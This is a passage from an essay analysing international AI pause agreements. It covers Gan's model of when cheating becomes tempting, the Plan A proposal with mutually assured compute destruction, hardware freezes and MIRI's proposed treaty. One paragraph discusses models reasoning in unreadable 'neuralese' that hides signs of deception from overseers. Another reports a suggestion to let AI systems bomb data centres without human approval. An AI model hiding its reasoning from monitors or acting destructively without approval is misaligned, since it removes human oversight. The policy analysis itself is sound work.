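Under the square-root rule, if all the limits ended at once, the leader's research would restart 58 per cent faster than before the pause, assuming its models were as useful for research as before. With the stepped limits, research would restart at its old speed and get about 26 per cent faster with each step, so the increase would be spread out but not prevented. If the steps were spread over two years instead of one, each would raise research speed by about 19 per cent.

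Raising the limit in steps is most useful if each step depends on safety tests of the current models. Fixed dates would let developers prepare and use everything they had saved as soon as the limit rose. A close rival would also pressure the leader to skip steps, which is another reason for a government to set the same limits for all its leading companies.

### Why a mutual pause weakens with time

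If the rival pauses too, the leader can wait longer than 12 months without being overtaken. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 12-month mutual pause with safety research leaves a 27 per cent global risk, hardly better than the 29 per cent after a pause by the leader alone. The risk falls to 7 per cent with a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month one. These figures are again based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is still 79 per cent.

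Cheating becomes easier as the pause goes on, because the follower gains chips while the gap stays the same. At the start, a secret programme would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capabilities. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

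Gan uses a simple game to estimate how long both countries would keep their agreement. In his example, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that nobody answers is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

chance of being caught in time ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

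As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep this chance at 32 per cent, which makes monitoring more expensive. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. Under Gan's cost assumption, monitoring reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

With a 32 per cent chance of detection, 68 per cent of secret advances would still succeed. That risk of detection may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it offers little protection against one that misjudges the odds or goes ahead anyway. By his formulas, cutting the success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring even at the start, and that monitoring would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

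The next table shows how the end date changes with the assumptions. The row for 2.5-fold growth comes from applying Gan's equations to the recent growth of the world's stock of compute. The other rows are his own results.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the planned end of the pause is too close for cheating to succeed |
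| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | About 27 |
| The takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
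| The follower's safety research matches the leader's | 25.5 |

The speed of the follower's own research matters especially. Earlier estimates of China's compute suggested that its own research might run at a quarter to a third of American speed. At that speed, the agreement would hold only until about month 8 or earlier.

The values 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 are invented, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports particular figures for the national interests behind them. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though the overtaken leader in his 36-month scenario still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to advance secretly, and the agreement could last longer.

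A higher estimate of the danger can also undermine the agreement. If governments believed that a race carried the 80 per cent risk in Gan's main scenario, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. Safety research during the pause would make the leader's threat to restart credible from month 6.1, but the agreement would hold only until month 10.4.

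The exact date therefore means little. The shrinking catch-up time is a more reliable result, because it follows directly from adding chips while models stay the same. A treaty could require faster detection each year, schedule an earlier restart or limit the growth of compute.

### Plan A and the "dry tinder" objection

The AI Futures Project's proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would let compute grow for many years. *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises the plan as one in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when models are at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Progress before 2035 comes mostly from adding chips, because governments hold back new methods. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies would have to make almost all their research public, but conversations with customers would stay private.

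Both countries would also track the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. At the end of 2025, the missing 1.5 per cent would have been about 300,000 H100 equivalents, as many as in Colossus 1. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project with such a small share of the world's chips would be too slow to beat the public ones, at least for the first few years. He reasons that if it could reach superintelligence in two years, unrestrained companies with far more chips could probably do so within months. On this reasoning, development without a deal is more worrying than small secret projects under one.

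Tom Davidson, in his article for Forethought, warns that the growing stock of chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. If the deal failed in 2033, developers would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030. Banned methods would build up too, because companies would publish new algorithms and the Consortium that runs the deal would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once.

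More companies and countries would also have the chips and knowledge for their own intelligence explosion. Each government might then cheat for fear that another would cheat first. Davidson worries, too, that Plan A would strengthen China. The United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent.

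### Destroying the new chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes to address this problem through mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could reach them without attacking the owner's territory. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the rival country. If the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the compute they had before it.

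Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a related form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Plan A would go further by having each country build data centres that the other could easily destroy.

Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation quickly enough. An intelligence explosion might be over within days, and millions of expert-level AIs could help the cheater find flaws in the inspection system. The cheater could also copy its models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start when both sides rebuilt.

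He also doubts that the other side could destroy the chips in time. The cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. A third AI power would make this harder still. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Davidson's greatest concern is that a country able to punish a cheater would choose not to. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation stops each country from striking first. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a country from punishing a cheater, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because the destruction would reduce its compute from half of America's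 to a tenth.

The doubts about speed are weaker if an intelligence explosion takes weeks, because a delay of a few days would then be less likely to be fatal. The earlier estimates that allowed for slow experiments or used the square-root rule gave five to seven weeks, even with 100 times the compute. The doubt about political will would remain. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could devastate two economies before anyone checked it.

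Kokotajlo responded to these criticisms in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects live public records of research to reveal violations much sooner than monthly visits by inspectors would. He agrees that destroying the chips would be enormously expensive, but considers the expense desirable because countries would otherwise threaten to destroy them over trade disputes. He argues that if other countries let a violation pass, they probably believe the new AI is fairly safe, and that the world would still have gained several years and be in less danger than it is now.

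This is a good answer for violations that really are fairly safe. It is less convincing when a government sees a serious danger but hesitates because of the cost, or misjudges the risk. Kokotajlo says his team's top concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. With so many more chips available, everyone would also have less time to correct the mistake. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related point that Plan A covers in detail how countries could destroy each other's compute but includes almost nothing about how they would make decisions.

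### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Davidson would start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, a country that wanted to race would first have to build more compute. According to Epoch AI, a very large data centre takes two to three years to build, and a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. In Gan's model, catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps growing, so freezing compute would also prevent that.

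Plan A doesn't reject this idea. *Suggestions For Further Work* lists a version of the plan that mainly limits compute, which it says would be easier to enforce, and Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with one. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy restrictions on the chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. He imagined a small agency hearing about a new foreign method early but acting so slowly that companies elsewhere copied it before talks with the foreign regulator made any progress. He thought governments would be much more competent at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories.

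Relying on better software instead of more chips could make models harder to understand. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of deception. More efficient models might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. A developer with plenty of chips could keep using readable models even if they needed ten times as much compute, but one with a fixed number of chips would have to run a far slower or smaller service to do so. Kokotajlo also suspects that existing safety methods are more likely to fail on a new kind of model than on a larger version of a familiar one.

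New methods can also leak to secret projects, which would not benefit from chips in a monitored data centre. Davidson suggests that developers improve security and favour scale-dependent methods, which are of little use to a project with few chips. Favouring these methods might not slow legal developers much if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past progress came from methods of this kind. Developers could also design their software to run poorly on any chips but their own.

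Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about which approach is easier to reverse. Davidson argues that governments can always permit more chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres if hardware growth proved dangerous. Kokotajlo replies that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Both are right, but an algorithm is much less dangerous without the chips to exploit it. Freezing hardware therefore leaves more time to respond if the deal fails, unless existing chips are already enough for a rapid intelligence explosion.

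Freezing hardware would achieve much less if software kept improving at its present speed. Most estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency were between threefold and tenfold, compared with 2.5-fold growth in chips. If better algorithms could fully replace extra chips, a secret project with a fixed stock of compute would need less time to catch up each year. Full replacement is unlikely because some methods depend on scale, but a freeze would still have to include limits on software.

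### Restricting training and research together

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at MIRI proposed a treaty that would restrict both AI training and AI research. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute, and even DeepSeek's relatively efficient V3.2-Exp used nearly four times as much. Countries would track AI chips and check how owners used them. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

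The ban on research is meant to prevent the stock of unused methods that Davidson fears Plan A would create. It would also help keep the training limit effective, because better algorithms would otherwise allow increasingly capable models below the limit. Tracking chips doesn't reduce their number, so a compute overhang would still grow if factories kept producing them for permitted uses. MIRI's researchers think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that AI progress could make it less effective and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

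Limits on research also have drawbacks. A participant in the Plan A discussion proposed criminal penalties for spreading new AI methods. One reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another was that if Chinese officials worked inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones, both governments would learn of any highly efficient method, and either could secretly use it.

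The most drastic suggestion in that discussion was to destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Its author expected that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, even if every country began racing as soon as the treaty failed, and countries could use that time to negotiate a new agreement. Another participant replied that the plan was possibly as good as Plan A or better, but noted that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more powerful if hardly anyone else had any. The plan's author answered that spies would probably discover such a project and that governments willing to destroy their own factories would also be willing to bomb it.
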